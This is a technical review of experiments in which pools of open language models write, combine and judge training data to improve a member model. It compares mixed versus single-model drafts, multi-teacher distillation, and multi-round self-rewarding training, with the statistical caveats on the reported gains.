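Random and combined answers helped only a little. If Llama's true baseline is the higher one (26.06 and 28.0), they didn't really help.

Using the reward model ArmoRM to pick the best of the five answers did much better. Without merging, this achieved 62% of the merged answers' gain on AlpacaEval 2 and 90% on Arena-Hard. Merging added another 8 points on AlpacaEval 2. It added only 2.2 points on Arena-Hard, which could easily be chance with 500 prompts, and made almost no difference on MT-Bench.

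So for hard requests, a good way of choosing between answers may be nearly as useful as a good aggregator. But ArmoRM is a specialized reward model from outside the mixture, so a pool that used it would no longer rely only on its own judgements.

### The mixture as a judge

Using a mixture had a smaller advantage for DPO. Wang and colleagues started each run from the same SFT version of Llama and changed only the judge.

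| Judge | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 43.77 | 40.8 | 8.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.35 | 45.1 | 8.36 |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.80 | 43.5 | 8.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56.81 | 48.8 | 8.31 |
| The mixture of these three | 57.23 | 48.3 | 8.58 |
| GPT-4o | 55.05 | 44.1 | 8.76 |
| ArmoRM | 57.79 | 42.3 | 8.56 |

Gemma 2 27B alone was about as good a judge as the mixture on the first two benchmarks and needed far fewer model calls. The mixture did better on MT-Bench, and a developer might not know in advance that Gemma was the best single judge. Still, most of the improvement from DPO didn't depend on mixing judges.

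On RewardBench, the mixture scored 85.6, compared with 84.6 for GPT-4o and 84.0 for the best single member. Having a model select the criteria added 1.1 points to the mixture's score and raised its accuracy on safety questions from 88.1 to 90.6.

ArmoRM scored 90.4 on RewardBench, but the student trained with it ranked second-lowest on Arena-Hard among the seven students trained with DPO. Those seven include one trained with PairRM, an older reward model. On PPE, a newer test of judges, ArmoRM scored 61.0, below the mixture's 66.1. Wang and colleagues argue that developers had by then tuned reward models too closely to RewardBench.

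### The fall in Llama's coding score

Since all three chat benchmarks rely on GPT-4's preferences, Wang and colleagues also tested the students on questions with known answers. Gemma's scores hardly changed, while some of Llama's rose and others fell.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 66.7 | 57.9 | 53.5 |
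| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 22.7 | 26.3 | 34.3 |
| MATH | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average | 52.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 |

Llama's HumanEval score fell by about 13 percentage points, or about 22 of the test's 164 problems. Wang and colleagues describe a slight decline during SFT "followed by recovery during the DPO stage". The average score followed this pattern, but the coding score fell at both stages.

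The average recovered mainly because of GPQA, and that gain is doubtful. GPQA questions have four options, and Llama's starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports 32.8 for the same model, close to its score after MoAA. Part of the apparent gain may have come from the trained model giving its answers in a format the test could score.

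In this experiment, Llama more than doubled its chat scores but became worse at programming. The training data contained no special coding material, and a better mix of prompts might prevent the decline. Checking a pool's progress with only chat benchmarks would miss it.

### Training the strongest member

For the self-improvement test, Wang and colleagues built a small mixture from Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All three proposed answers, and Gemma, the strongest, also combined them. The researchers then used SFT to train Gemma on the combined answers.

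| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 19.88 | 16.3 | 7.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.06 | 28.0 | 8.34 |
| Gemma 2 9B before training | 48.54 | 40.6 | 8.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B after training | 54.19 | 44.0 | 8.78 |
| The small mixture | 58.62 | 48.1 | 8.65 |

This meets the definition of self-improvement, since no model outside the pool wrote or judged the training answers. Gemma closed about 56% of the gap to the mixture on AlpacaEval 2 and 45% on Arena-Hard. An appendix gives a lower AlpacaEval 2 score for the mixture, 56.62, so one of the two scores is probably a typo. Using the lower score, Gemma closed 70% of the gap.

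In delta learning, SFT helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student. This result fits that finding, because the mixture of Gemma and two weaker models was stronger than Gemma alone, so it was in effect a stronger supervisor.

Gemma read three drafts, one of them its own, before writing each answer it trained on. SFT then taught it to give answers without the drafts that were closer to the ones it wrote with them. Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, training it to behave without a hint as it does when given one.

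The choice of aggregator mattered a lot. The appendix also has results for the same three proposers with a different model combining their answers.

| Aggregator | AlpacaEval 2, alone | AlpacaEval 2, combining | Arena-Hard, alone | Arena-Hard, combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.54 | 56.62 | 40.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.06 | 30.73 | 28.0 | 36.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.88 | 26.75 | 16.3 | 25.4 |

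All three models wrote better answers after reading the drafts, but Llama scored only 30.73 on AlpacaEval 2. It would have scored about 48 by copying Gemma's draft every time. A weak aggregator can therefore lose most of the benefit of a strong proposer. Adding a third layer to the Gemma version raised its Arena-Hard score to 51.0 but slightly lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score.

The small mixture was also a surprisingly good teacher compared with the large one. After SFT on the large mixture's answers, Gemma scored 53.79 on AlpacaEval 2 and 47.6 on Arena-Hard. With the small mixture, it scored 54.19 and 44.0. The much larger teachers therefore gave no advantage on AlpacaEval 2 and a 3.6-point advantage on Arena-Hard. One possible reason is that Gemma learns more easily from text in its own style. The result is encouraging for a developer without access to a stronger model.

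DPO might have produced further gains. In the main experiment, it raised Gemma's scores by 10 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 8 on Arena-Hard, more than SFT had. But Wang and colleagues didn't try DPO with the small mixture as the judge, so they tested whether a pool's answers can improve its best member but not whether its judgements can.

### How certain is the gain?

A benchmark is a sample of possible prompts, so another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model has a win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts, the standard error is roughly

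$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For win rates near 50%, this is about 1.8 percentage points with AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts and 2.2 with Arena-Hard's 500. The error of a difference between two separate scores is larger, because both are uncertain:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gain}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{before}}^2+\text{SE}_{\text{after}}^2}$$

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's gain | 5.65 | 3.4 |
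| Standard error of the gain | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Approximate 95% interval | 0.8 to 10.5 | −2.7 to 9.5 |

By this estimate, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 is probably real but could be quite small, and the gain on Arena-Hard could be due to chance.

The estimate probably overstates the uncertainty, because Gemma answered the same prompts before and after training. If a benchmark has many prompts that suit Gemma, both scores rise and the difference is unaffected. Comparing the scores prompt by prompt would give a narrower interval. Scores also rose on all three benchmarks, which would be less likely if training had done nothing.

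However, the formula leaves out some sources of error. The model's answers vary between runs, although this seems to matter less. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper, the standard deviation over three runs was 0.2 to 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2. A second training run might also produce a somewhat better or worse student, and Wang and colleagues report only one score for the trained Gemma.

The results also call for caution because the baselines differ between tables. Gemma starts at 48.54 on AlpacaEval 2 and 40.6 on Arena-Hard in this experiment, but at 47.43 and 42.0 in the main results. Measured from the main-results baselines, it gains 6.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and only 2.0 on Arena-Hard. Llama's two Arena-Hard baselines differ by 8.5 points, which is more than twice Gemma's gain on that benchmark from either baseline and too much to be sampling error. If the researchers changed the evaluation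 between tables, a similar change could affect the comparison of Gemma before and after training.

The main text gives the SFT learning rate as $8\times10^{-6}$, but an appendix gives it as $8\times10^{-7}$, so anyone repeating the experiment would also have to guess which to use.

### The missing control

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from mixing models. Gemma might have improved just as much by writing three drafts itself, combining them and training on the result. Wang and colleagues didn't run this control, so their experiment can't show that Llama and Mistral contributed anything.

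The 2024 paper gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. In that paper, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat combined either answers from different models or repeated answers from one model, which seems to have been Qwen itself.

| Number of proposed answers | Different models | One model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 58.8 | 54.5 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 56.1 |
| 6 | 61.3 | 56.7 |

On AlpacaEval 2, proposals from different models scored higher than proposals from one model in each comparison, but using one model gave much of the same benefit. Going from one proposal to three raised the score by 10.2 points with different models and by 8.3 points with one. Even a single proposal gave 47.8, compared with 43.9 when Qwen answered the prompt directly, so having a model write a second version of an answer may already help.

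The choice of single model also matters. When WizardLM supplied all the proposals, Qwen's combined answers scored 63.8, higher than when six different models supplied them. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* later focused on this comparison and found that samples from the best single model often work better than a mixture.

The case for a single model could be even stronger in the small mixture, because Llama and Mistral were much weaker than Gemma on AlpacaEval 2. They may still have supplied facts or ideas that Gemma lacked. If they didn't, the experiment shows that one model can improve itself by combining its own drafts, and a developer could skip assembling a pool.

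### One round, judged by GPT-4

Wang and colleagues present the result as evidence that their method can improve open models "without reliance on stronger external supervision". Together AI goes further, claiming that such a pipeline can "continuously enhance model performance". The experiment had only one round, so it can't support Together AI's claim. A trained Gemma could replace the original in the mixture and help write better answers for the next round, but the members might also become more alike and leave less to learn. Other researchers have since tried several rounds.

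The result is also weak evidence about the strongest open models. The best model in the pool had 9 billion parameters, and far better open-weight models already existed. A method that improves Gemma 2 9B might not work on a model whose mistakes are harder for its peers to detect.

GPT-4 didn't write or judge the small mixture's training data, but it judged the benchmarks, so some of the gain may reflect a style that GPT-4 rates highly. Length is unlikely to be the main reason, since AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it, but the correction doesn't cover tone or formatting. Wang and colleagues didn't report knowledge, math or coding scores for the Gemma trained on the small mixture, so it isn't clear whether it had a drop similar to Llama's in coding.

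In the main experiment, GPT-4 also helped select the teachers. Wang and colleagues compared several mixtures on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which GPT-4 judges, and chose the one with the most balanced scores to write the SFT data. With Qwen2 72B as the aggregator, for example, the mixture scored 79.3 on Arena-Hard but only 59.81 on AlpacaEval 2, while the chosen version scored 75.9 and 62.50. They then tested the students on the same benchmark prompts they had used to choose the teachers, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

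They also tried an automatic search for better proposers, using an older mixture. The search scored each candidate on 50 AlpacaEval prompts and 50 Arena-Hard prompts, again with GPT-4 as the evaluator. A developer without a stronger evaluator would need another way to choose proposers, such as human ratings or tasks with checkable answers.

### Inherited supervision

The models in both mixtures had also learned from stronger models before Wang and colleagues used them. This is clearest for Gemma 2 9B, which was a proposer, the aggregator and the student in the self-improvement test. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google used larger models at three stages of its training:

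- In pretraining, Gemma learned to match a larger model's next-token probabilities on 8 trillion tokens.
- In SFT, a larger model had written most of the example answers.
- In reinforcement learning, the reward model was about ten times larger than Gemma.

Google trained a 2-billion-parameter model in two ways, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and on text alone. After the same amount of training, the model averaged 67.7 on three benchmarks with the teacher and 60.3 without it. So a good part of Gemma's ability probably comes from larger models.

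Llama 3.1 8B had similar help. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama models in post-training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that data from a larger model made the 8B and 70B versions significantly better at coding. People also supplied many of the preference judgements.

Mistral's history is harder to trace. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) report in *Mistral 7B* that they trained the first Instruct version on public instruction datasets from Hugging Face, without proprietary data. They don't name the datasets, but many public ones at the time contained answers from OpenAI's models. Wang and colleagues used a later version, and Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3* gives no information about its fine-tuning data.

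Closed models had some influence on the main experiment through WizardLM-2, the strongest proposer. WizardLM's developers describe a "co-teaching" stage in which their models and several open and closed models taught each other through simulated chats, quality judgements and suggested improvements. A mixture of open-weight models can therefore pass on what its members learned from closed ones.

This limits how far the self-improvement result applies, but doesn't disqualify it. Earlier supervision may have given Gemma abilities that it seldom used until the drafts helped bring them out. It may also have left Gemma less room to improve. Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemma gained less than Llama in the main experiment because Google had already distilled so much into it. The experiment can't separate these effects. Whoever builds the strongest model would have to start from one without this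 earlier supervision, since no larger model would exist to teach it.

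## Experiments comparing mixed models with repeated samples from one model

It isn't clear whether Gemma 2 9B needed the other models' drafts or could have used several of its own. In 2025, *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* made a similar comparison with several other models but didn't train any model on the combined answers, so its results only show which drafts lead to better answers. Other researchers have trained students on data from several models, though mostly larger ones.

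### Six models, or one model six times

The researchers used the same aggregator (Qwen1.5-110B-Chat) and six proposers as the original Mixture-of-Agents paper, and compared that mixture with Self-MoA, in which WizardLM-2 8x22B, the best of the six models on AlpacaEval 2, wrote all six drafts. Self-MoA scored 65.7 on that benchmark, compared with 59.1 for the two-layer mixture, in which each model wrote one draft. A three-layer mixture scored 65.4 but needed 13 model calls per prompt instead of 7. On MT-Bench, the difference between Self-MoA and the two-layer mixture was small (9.13 against 9.06).

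Self-MoA kept its advantage when the drafts weren't merged. The researchers asked Qwen to pick the most consistent of six drafts instead of writing a new answer. It scored 60.2 when WizardLM wrote all six drafts and 53.8 when six different models wrote one each. WizardLM scored 53.1 alone, so picking from the mixed drafts this way gained only 0.7 points.

Wang and colleagues had found the opposite, but their single model seems to have been Qwen. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* also suggests that a weaker proposer explains their result. The original paper's scores for each source of drafts support this.

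| Source of the drafts | Its score alone | Score of the combined answers |
|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 8x22B | 51.3 | 63.8 |
| All six models | – | 61.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| dbrx-instruct | 25.4 | 55.1 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 30.9 | 54.8 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 36.6 | 53.3 |

The six single sources averaged 57.4, and the mixture beat all of them except the best one, WizardLM. So the two papers disagree mostly because they chose different models for the comparison. Mixing is a reasonable choice for a developer who doesn't know which model writes the best drafts. The size of WizardLM's advantage is uncertain, since it is 6.6 points in the later paper but 2.5 in the original.

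A model can write more useful drafts than a higher-scoring one. Qwen1.5 110B wrote better answers from Llama 3 70B's drafts than from its own, even though Llama scored almost 10 points lower.

Self-MoA's best-known result also used two models, with WizardLM writing the drafts and Qwen combining them. WizardLM was a poor aggregator in the original paper, so it might have done much worse by itself. The researchers did test two versions of Gemma 2 9B with extra preference training, each of which combined four of its own drafts. On AlpacaEval 2, one rose from 76.7 to 78.5 and the other from 72.4 to 75.0. These gains are much smaller, although both models started from very high scores.

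### Mixing three specialists

Mixing general chat models may bring too little benefit, so the researchers also tried three models with different strengths. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was best at MMLU, a test of general knowledge. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite was best at CRUX, which asks for the input or output of short Python functions. Qwen2-Math-7B was best at MATH.

The researchers tested 13 mixtures of six drafts from three models, such as two drafts from each model, or four from the coding model and two from the math model. Qwen2-7B-Instruct combined the drafts. The researchers compared these mixtures with repeated drafts from the best model for each test.

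| | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, one answer | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Best model's drafts, combined by Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Best model's drafts, combined by the same model | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

No mixture beat repeated drafts from the best model on any of the tests. On CRUX and MATH, the best mixture did worse than a single answer from the specialist. On MMLU, the best mixture was 0.1 points behind, or about three questions out of 3,000.

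The aggregator, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, was part of the problem. It is much weaker at math than the math specialist, and its combined answers were worse than the specialist's single answers even when all the drafts came from the specialist. The specialist gained only 0.2 points from combining its own drafts, but this wasn't a full test because its short context window limited it to three drafts.

In practice, questions often come without any indication of which specialist suits them. The researchers simulated this by averaging the three scores, as if all the questions came from one mixed test.

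| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| The coder, one answer | 54.7 |
| Six drafts from the coder | 59.7 |
| Four drafts from the coder, two from the math model | 59.9 |
| Three drafts from each of these two | 60.0 |
| The right specialist for each test, one answer | 61.7 |
| The right specialist, combining its own drafts | 63.8 |

The coder had the highest average of the three models. Two of the 13 mixtures beat six drafts from the coder, by 0.17 and 0.35 points, and the other 11 scored lower. Margins this small could easily be due to chance. CRUX scores varied more than scores on the other benchmarks, and when the researchers gave CRUX less weight to correct for this, the margins grew to 0.59 and 0.71.

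The fifth row, derived from the models' separate scores, shows that sending each question to the right specialist and taking its first answer would beat every mixture. The specialists had complementary strengths, but the aggregator lost much of this advantage by reading weak drafts along with strong ones.

### The trade-off between quality and diversity

Adding a different model to a mixture usually makes the drafts more varied but lowers their average quality if the new model is weaker. To find out whether variety or quality matters more, the researchers ran over 200 experiments with different mixtures and sampling temperatures, about 70 for each of the three tests.

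They measured quality $q$ as the average accuracy of the six proposers. For diversity $d$, they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many truly different answers a set contains:

$$d=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the answers, divided by the number of answers. Six identical answers have a score of 1, and six completely different ones have a score of 6. If the answers form two groups of three, identical within each group and completely different between groups, the score is 2.

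The researchers then fitted a linear regression that predicts the accuracy $t$ of the combined answers:

$$t=\alpha q+\beta d+\gamma$$

Both $q$ and $d$ were rescaled so that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation.

| Test | Quality ($\alpha$) | Diversity ($\beta$) | Fall in quality that cancels one unit of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
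| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.72 |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.60 |

The last column is $\beta/\alpha$, in standard deviations. If a new model makes the drafts on CRUX one standard deviation more diverse, the regression predicts a gain of 1.4 points, but a fall of only 0.31 standard deviations in average quality would cancel it.

Diversity clearly helped on all three tests when quality stayed the same, but the paper's best results came from mixtures with high quality and fairly low diversity.

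The statistical model explained 69% to 77% of the variation in accuracy. On MMLU, it explained 90% when the measure of quality gave more weight to the strongest proposers. The researchers suggest that a capable aggregator relies more on the better drafts, so one weak proposer may do less harm than its effect on average quality implies. The same weighting didn't improve the fit on MATH, where the aggregator was weak.

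The figures apply only to these three models and one aggregator. A better aggregator might ignore poor drafts and make diversity more valuable.

### Beating the average model or the best one

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about mixing. They tested groups of models that vote or debate, and report that two different agents can match or beat 16 identical ones. An agent here is a model with a particular set of instructions, so two agents can differ in their instructions, their tools or the model itself.

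They explain this with "effective channels", which are similar to the effective number of independent voters. Suppose each effective channel has a probability $\alpha$ of supplying missing evidence (this is a different $\alpha$ from the one in the regression). Under their assumptions, the share of the original uncertainty that remains after $K$ channels is at most

$$(1-\alpha)^K$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.3, two channels leave at most 49% of the uncertainty and four leave at most 24%. Sixteen copies of one model may amount to only two channels because they repeat the same reasoning. A second model helps if its reasoning is different enough to add another channel.

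However, the study's main comparison between models is between a mixture of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and the average of the three. To show that mixing helps, the mixture has to beat its best member, which is harder. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 agents drawn from these three models, each with a different persona, was 92.1% accurate. In a separate test, the FuseChat-3.0 project reported 91.7% for a single answer from Qwen 2.5 7B. The two tests may have used different prompts and questions, but the best member seems to have been about as accurate as the group.

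The study also found that personas can add variety without adding models. With eight voting agents, giving them different personas raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.5% to 93.7%. The reported scores suggest that the test had only about 126 questions, in which case the gain is four more correct answers.

### Training on answers from several models

Better answers from combined models don't necessarily make better training data, because the student model may not be able to learn from them. *FuseChat-3.0* (Yang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest experiment here with mixed training data. It used four open-weight models with 27 to 123 billion parameters to train five students with 1 to 9 billion.

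For each general prompt, every source model wrote five answers, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer across all the models went into the SFT data. For DPO, the researchers paired the best and worst answers from the same model, because if the two came from different models, the student might learn to prefer one model's style instead of the better answer. The researchers checked math answers against known solutions and ran code against tests.

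| Student | AlpacaEval 2 before | After SFT | After DPO | Average of all tests before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3 | 41.3 | 65.4 | 40.5 | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.1 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 43.9 | 44.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.2 | 34.2 | 63.6 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 52.9 |

Most of the improvement came from DPO. SFT lowered Qwen's average even though the answers came from much larger models and ArmoRM had picked the best of 20. Qwen's final gain came entirely from the four chat benchmarks. On the other ten tests, its average was 60.0 before training and 59.9 afterwards, and its score on HumanEval fell from 85.4 to 79.9.

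This is distillation, like the main Mixture-of-Agents experiment. The main results also omit a student trained on 20 answers from the best source alone, so they don't show whether using four sources helped.

In *Skill Weaving*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a rough comparison with training on one model's own answers. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer prompts in several fields, such as math, coding and dialogue. They used simple rules, such as whether code passed its tests, to separate helpful answers from harmful ones, then trained Llama on the results with DPO. Their full system, SkillWeave, trains a separate version for each field and compresses the differences into small add-on modules. They also trained a single ordinary Llama on all the same data.

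| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | FuseChat-3.0 | Own answers, one model | Own answers, SkillWeave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | 84.5 | 88.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 51.9 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 62.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 69.5 | 71.3 | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 75.4 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 77.8 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 65.8 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 76.2 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 88.6 |
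| AlpacaEval 2 | 28.3 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 52.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 75.9 | 80.2 | 77.8 | 79.1 |

SkillWeave beat FuseChat on all six tests of math, coding and reasoning, but its modules bring it to 10 billion parameters, compared with FuseChat's 8 billion. The ordinary Llama, a fairer comparison, averaged 73.0 on those tests, and FuseChat averaged 73.3, so Llama's own filtered answers were nearly as useful there as answers from four much larger models.

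In chat, however, FuseChat was far ahead on AlpacaEval 2, perhaps because simple rules don't work for choosing the better of two ordinary chat answers. The projects also used different prompts and amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sources.

### Mixed and single-model debates

*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared more similar setups. Five models debated each problem over several rounds, reading and revising each other's reasoning. The researchers kept reasoning that led to the known correct answer and trained a smaller student model on it. They tried SFT on this reasoning, SFT on several different solutions per problem, and reinforcement learning with a reward model that scored each step.

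In most of the experiments, the debaters were copies of one model. One experiment instead used five different models with roughly 14 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, Devstral Small 2, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-reasoning. The mixed team improved both students on GSM8K. Qwen3-1.7B gained about 0.5 points with each method, or seven of 1,319 questions. Gemma-7B, an older model, gained 1.9 to 2.7 points. Luo and colleagues conclude that mixed teams can provide complementary reasoning.

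But five copies of Qwen3-32B were much better teachers for Gemma-7B.

| Training method | Gemma-7B before | After the mixed team | After five copies of Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.1 | 53.0 | 54.7 to 67.3 |
| SFT on several solutions | 51.1 | 53.8 | 58.2 to 73.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.1 | 53.2 | 62.5 to 63.6 |

The ranges cover four sets of training problems. The paper doesn't clearly state which set the mixed team used, but the single-model team outperformed it with all four. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results of the two kinds of team were closer. Mixing may have lowered the quality of the teaching, since Guha and colleagues had found that a close relative of Phi-4-reasoning was a poor teacher.

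The paper also tests repeated samples in a setup closer to self-improvement. The researchers had copies of Qwen3-8B debate each other, then trained Qwen3-8B on the results. Its GSM8K score fell slightly from 88.2 in all eight SFT runs, to between 86.4 and 88.1, and rose to at most 88.5 with reinforcement learning. The model was already good at these problems, and it seems to have learned almost nothing from its own debates, even though the researchers used known answers to remove mistakes. They trained each student only once per setting, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

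### When teachers disagree

Adding teachers can also make a student worse. *Exploring Knowledge Purification in Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) studied students that learn to answer multiple-choice questions and to reproduce their teachers' explanations. With $n$ teachers, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lambda_j\mathcal{L}_j$$

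$\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}$ measures the student's errors on the questions, $\mathcal{L}_j$ measures how badly it reproduces teacher $j$'s explanations, and $\lambda_j$ is that teacher's weight. If one teacher argues for option A and another for option B, this loss trains the student to produce both arguments. The researchers call this knowledge conflict. As they added more teachers, the student's accuracy eventually fell.

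They then compared several ways of using four teachers. The table shows the results for their largest student, FLAN-T5 large, which has 783 million parameters.

| Explanations used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 63.2 |
| All four teachers' | 62.5 |
| One explanation merged from all four | 63.3 |
| One teacher's, chosen by the best router | 67.2 |
| One teacher's, chosen by reinforcement learning | 67.6 |

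A router is a small model that predicts which teacher will do best on a question. Choosing one teacher this way added four points, while using all four teachers or merging their explanations was no better than using none. The two smaller students showed the same pattern. In the chat experiments, however, merging usually beat choosing. A merged chat answer can include useful points from several drafts, but a multiple-choice question has only one right answer.

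The teachers' unequal accuracy probably made the problem worse. Two averaged 66% and 68% on the questions, and the other two averaged 49% and 50%, so some of the harm may have come from weak teachers rather than from conflict between good ones. One of the weak teachers, BioMistral, was a specialist that got 73% of the biomedical questions right but only 23% of the riddles. A router can send such a model only the questions it suits. But the routers learned from questions with known answers, so a pool would need those answers from an outside source.

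### When mixing pays

The case for mixing is strongest when the models are about equally good. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B-Instruct have similar MMLU scores, 66.4 and 66.2. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* tested three sets of six drafts from these two models and used Qwen to aggregate each set.

| Drafts | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Six from Qwen | 69.0 |
| Three from each | 70.7 |
| Six from Llama | 71.3 |

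The best result used two models, because Llama wrote the six drafts and Qwen combined them. The researchers count it as another win for a single model because Llama's drafts beat the mixture. Only the first row uses one model, and it has the lowest score. Qwen gained 2.9 points by combining its own drafts and another 2.3 when Llama wrote them instead. The researchers didn't report how well Llama combines its own drafts, so Llama alone might have done just as well.

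Qwen also combined 30 of its own drafts, first alone and then with drafts from a second model. Adding Llama's drafts raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding drafts from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which scores about five points lower than Qwen on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5%. This is the clearest evidence that another model can contribute something that more samples from the same model can't, and that even a moderately weaker model can lower accuracy.

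Using several models that aren't equally good overall helps only if they have different strengths and there is a reliable way to choose between them. The three specialists and the four teachers met these conditions, and in both cases choosing the right model for each question worked better than mixing everything together.

The small pool that improved Gemma 2 9B met neither condition very well, since the other two models were much weaker and nothing directed each question to the model best at it. The missing control, which would use Gemma's own drafts, would be worth running on stronger models as well as on Gemma, since most models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier.

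## Experiments that repeat the training for several rounds

Gemma 2 9B improved after one round of training on its pool's combined answers. Over more rounds, the gains could add up, shrink quickly, or turn into losses. Researchers have repeated the training both with single models that judge themselves and with pools, though most stopped after eight rounds or fewer.

### One model judging itself

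Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started with a pretrained Llama 2 70B. They ran SFT on 3,200 human-written answers from OpenAssistant and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, which they built from human rankings. Each later round went as follows:

1. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which stays the same throughout, writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
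3. The same model grades every answer from 0 to 5, three times over, and the researchers average the grades.
4. They run DPO with the highest-graded answer as the chosen one and the lowest-graded as the rejected one.

The updated model then writes and grades the answers for the next round.

The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.94% after supervised fine-tuning to 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Llama 2 Chat 70B, Meta's post-trained version, scored 13.87%. The model's judgments also improved slightly, matching human rankings on 81.7% of pairs, up from 78.7%.

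But its answers grew from an average of 1,092 characters to 2,552, and these win rates aren't corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues later showed that asking for more detail could raise a win rate by tens of points, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain is real. Over the same two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions. The researchers also used Claude 2 to decide when to stop training, so a closed model had some influence on the result.

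*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) is a better test because it reports length-controlled win rates and starts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. When several answers have similarly high grades, the method uses the shortest as the preferred answer in training. It also trains the model to grade answers. The model compares two of its own gradings of the same answer and picks the one it judges more accurate, and DPO then trains it to prefer such gradings.

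The researchers first ran SFT on human-ranked grading examples, then ran four training rounds with 5,000 prompts each. Each prompt had seven answers and each answer was graded 11 times, so a round needed about 385,000 gradings. They ran Self-Rewarding in the same setup for comparison.

| | AlpacaEval 2, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
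|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92 | 22.92 | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| After SFT on grading examples | 25.47 | 25.47 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| Round 1 | 26.93 | 27.85 | 23.2 | 25.1 |
| Round 2 | 30.38 | 32.66 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Round 3 | 34.87 | 35.45 | 28.2 | 27.6 |
| Round 4 | 35.49 | 39.44 | 27.3 | 29.1 |

Self-Rewarding had almost stopped improving by the fourth round, while Meta-Rewarding was still gaining on AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, 3.6 points of Meta-Rewarding's 8.5-point gain came from training on human-ranked examples, before the model had judged any of its own answers. The four rounds added the other 4.9 points, and each score has a margin of error of about two points.

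When the researchers replaced the model's own grades with those of a larger outside reward model, Starling-RM-34B, the score after the first round was 24.63 instead of 27.85, perhaps because Starling gave long answers higher grades.

Meta-Rewarding's gains might not have lasted much longer, because the judging soon deteriorated. When the model compared two gradings with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. The average grade it gave to the original Llama's answers rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The researchers trained the judging only in the first two rounds. They also found that the model improved little at judging answers it hadn't written, which members of a pool have to do.

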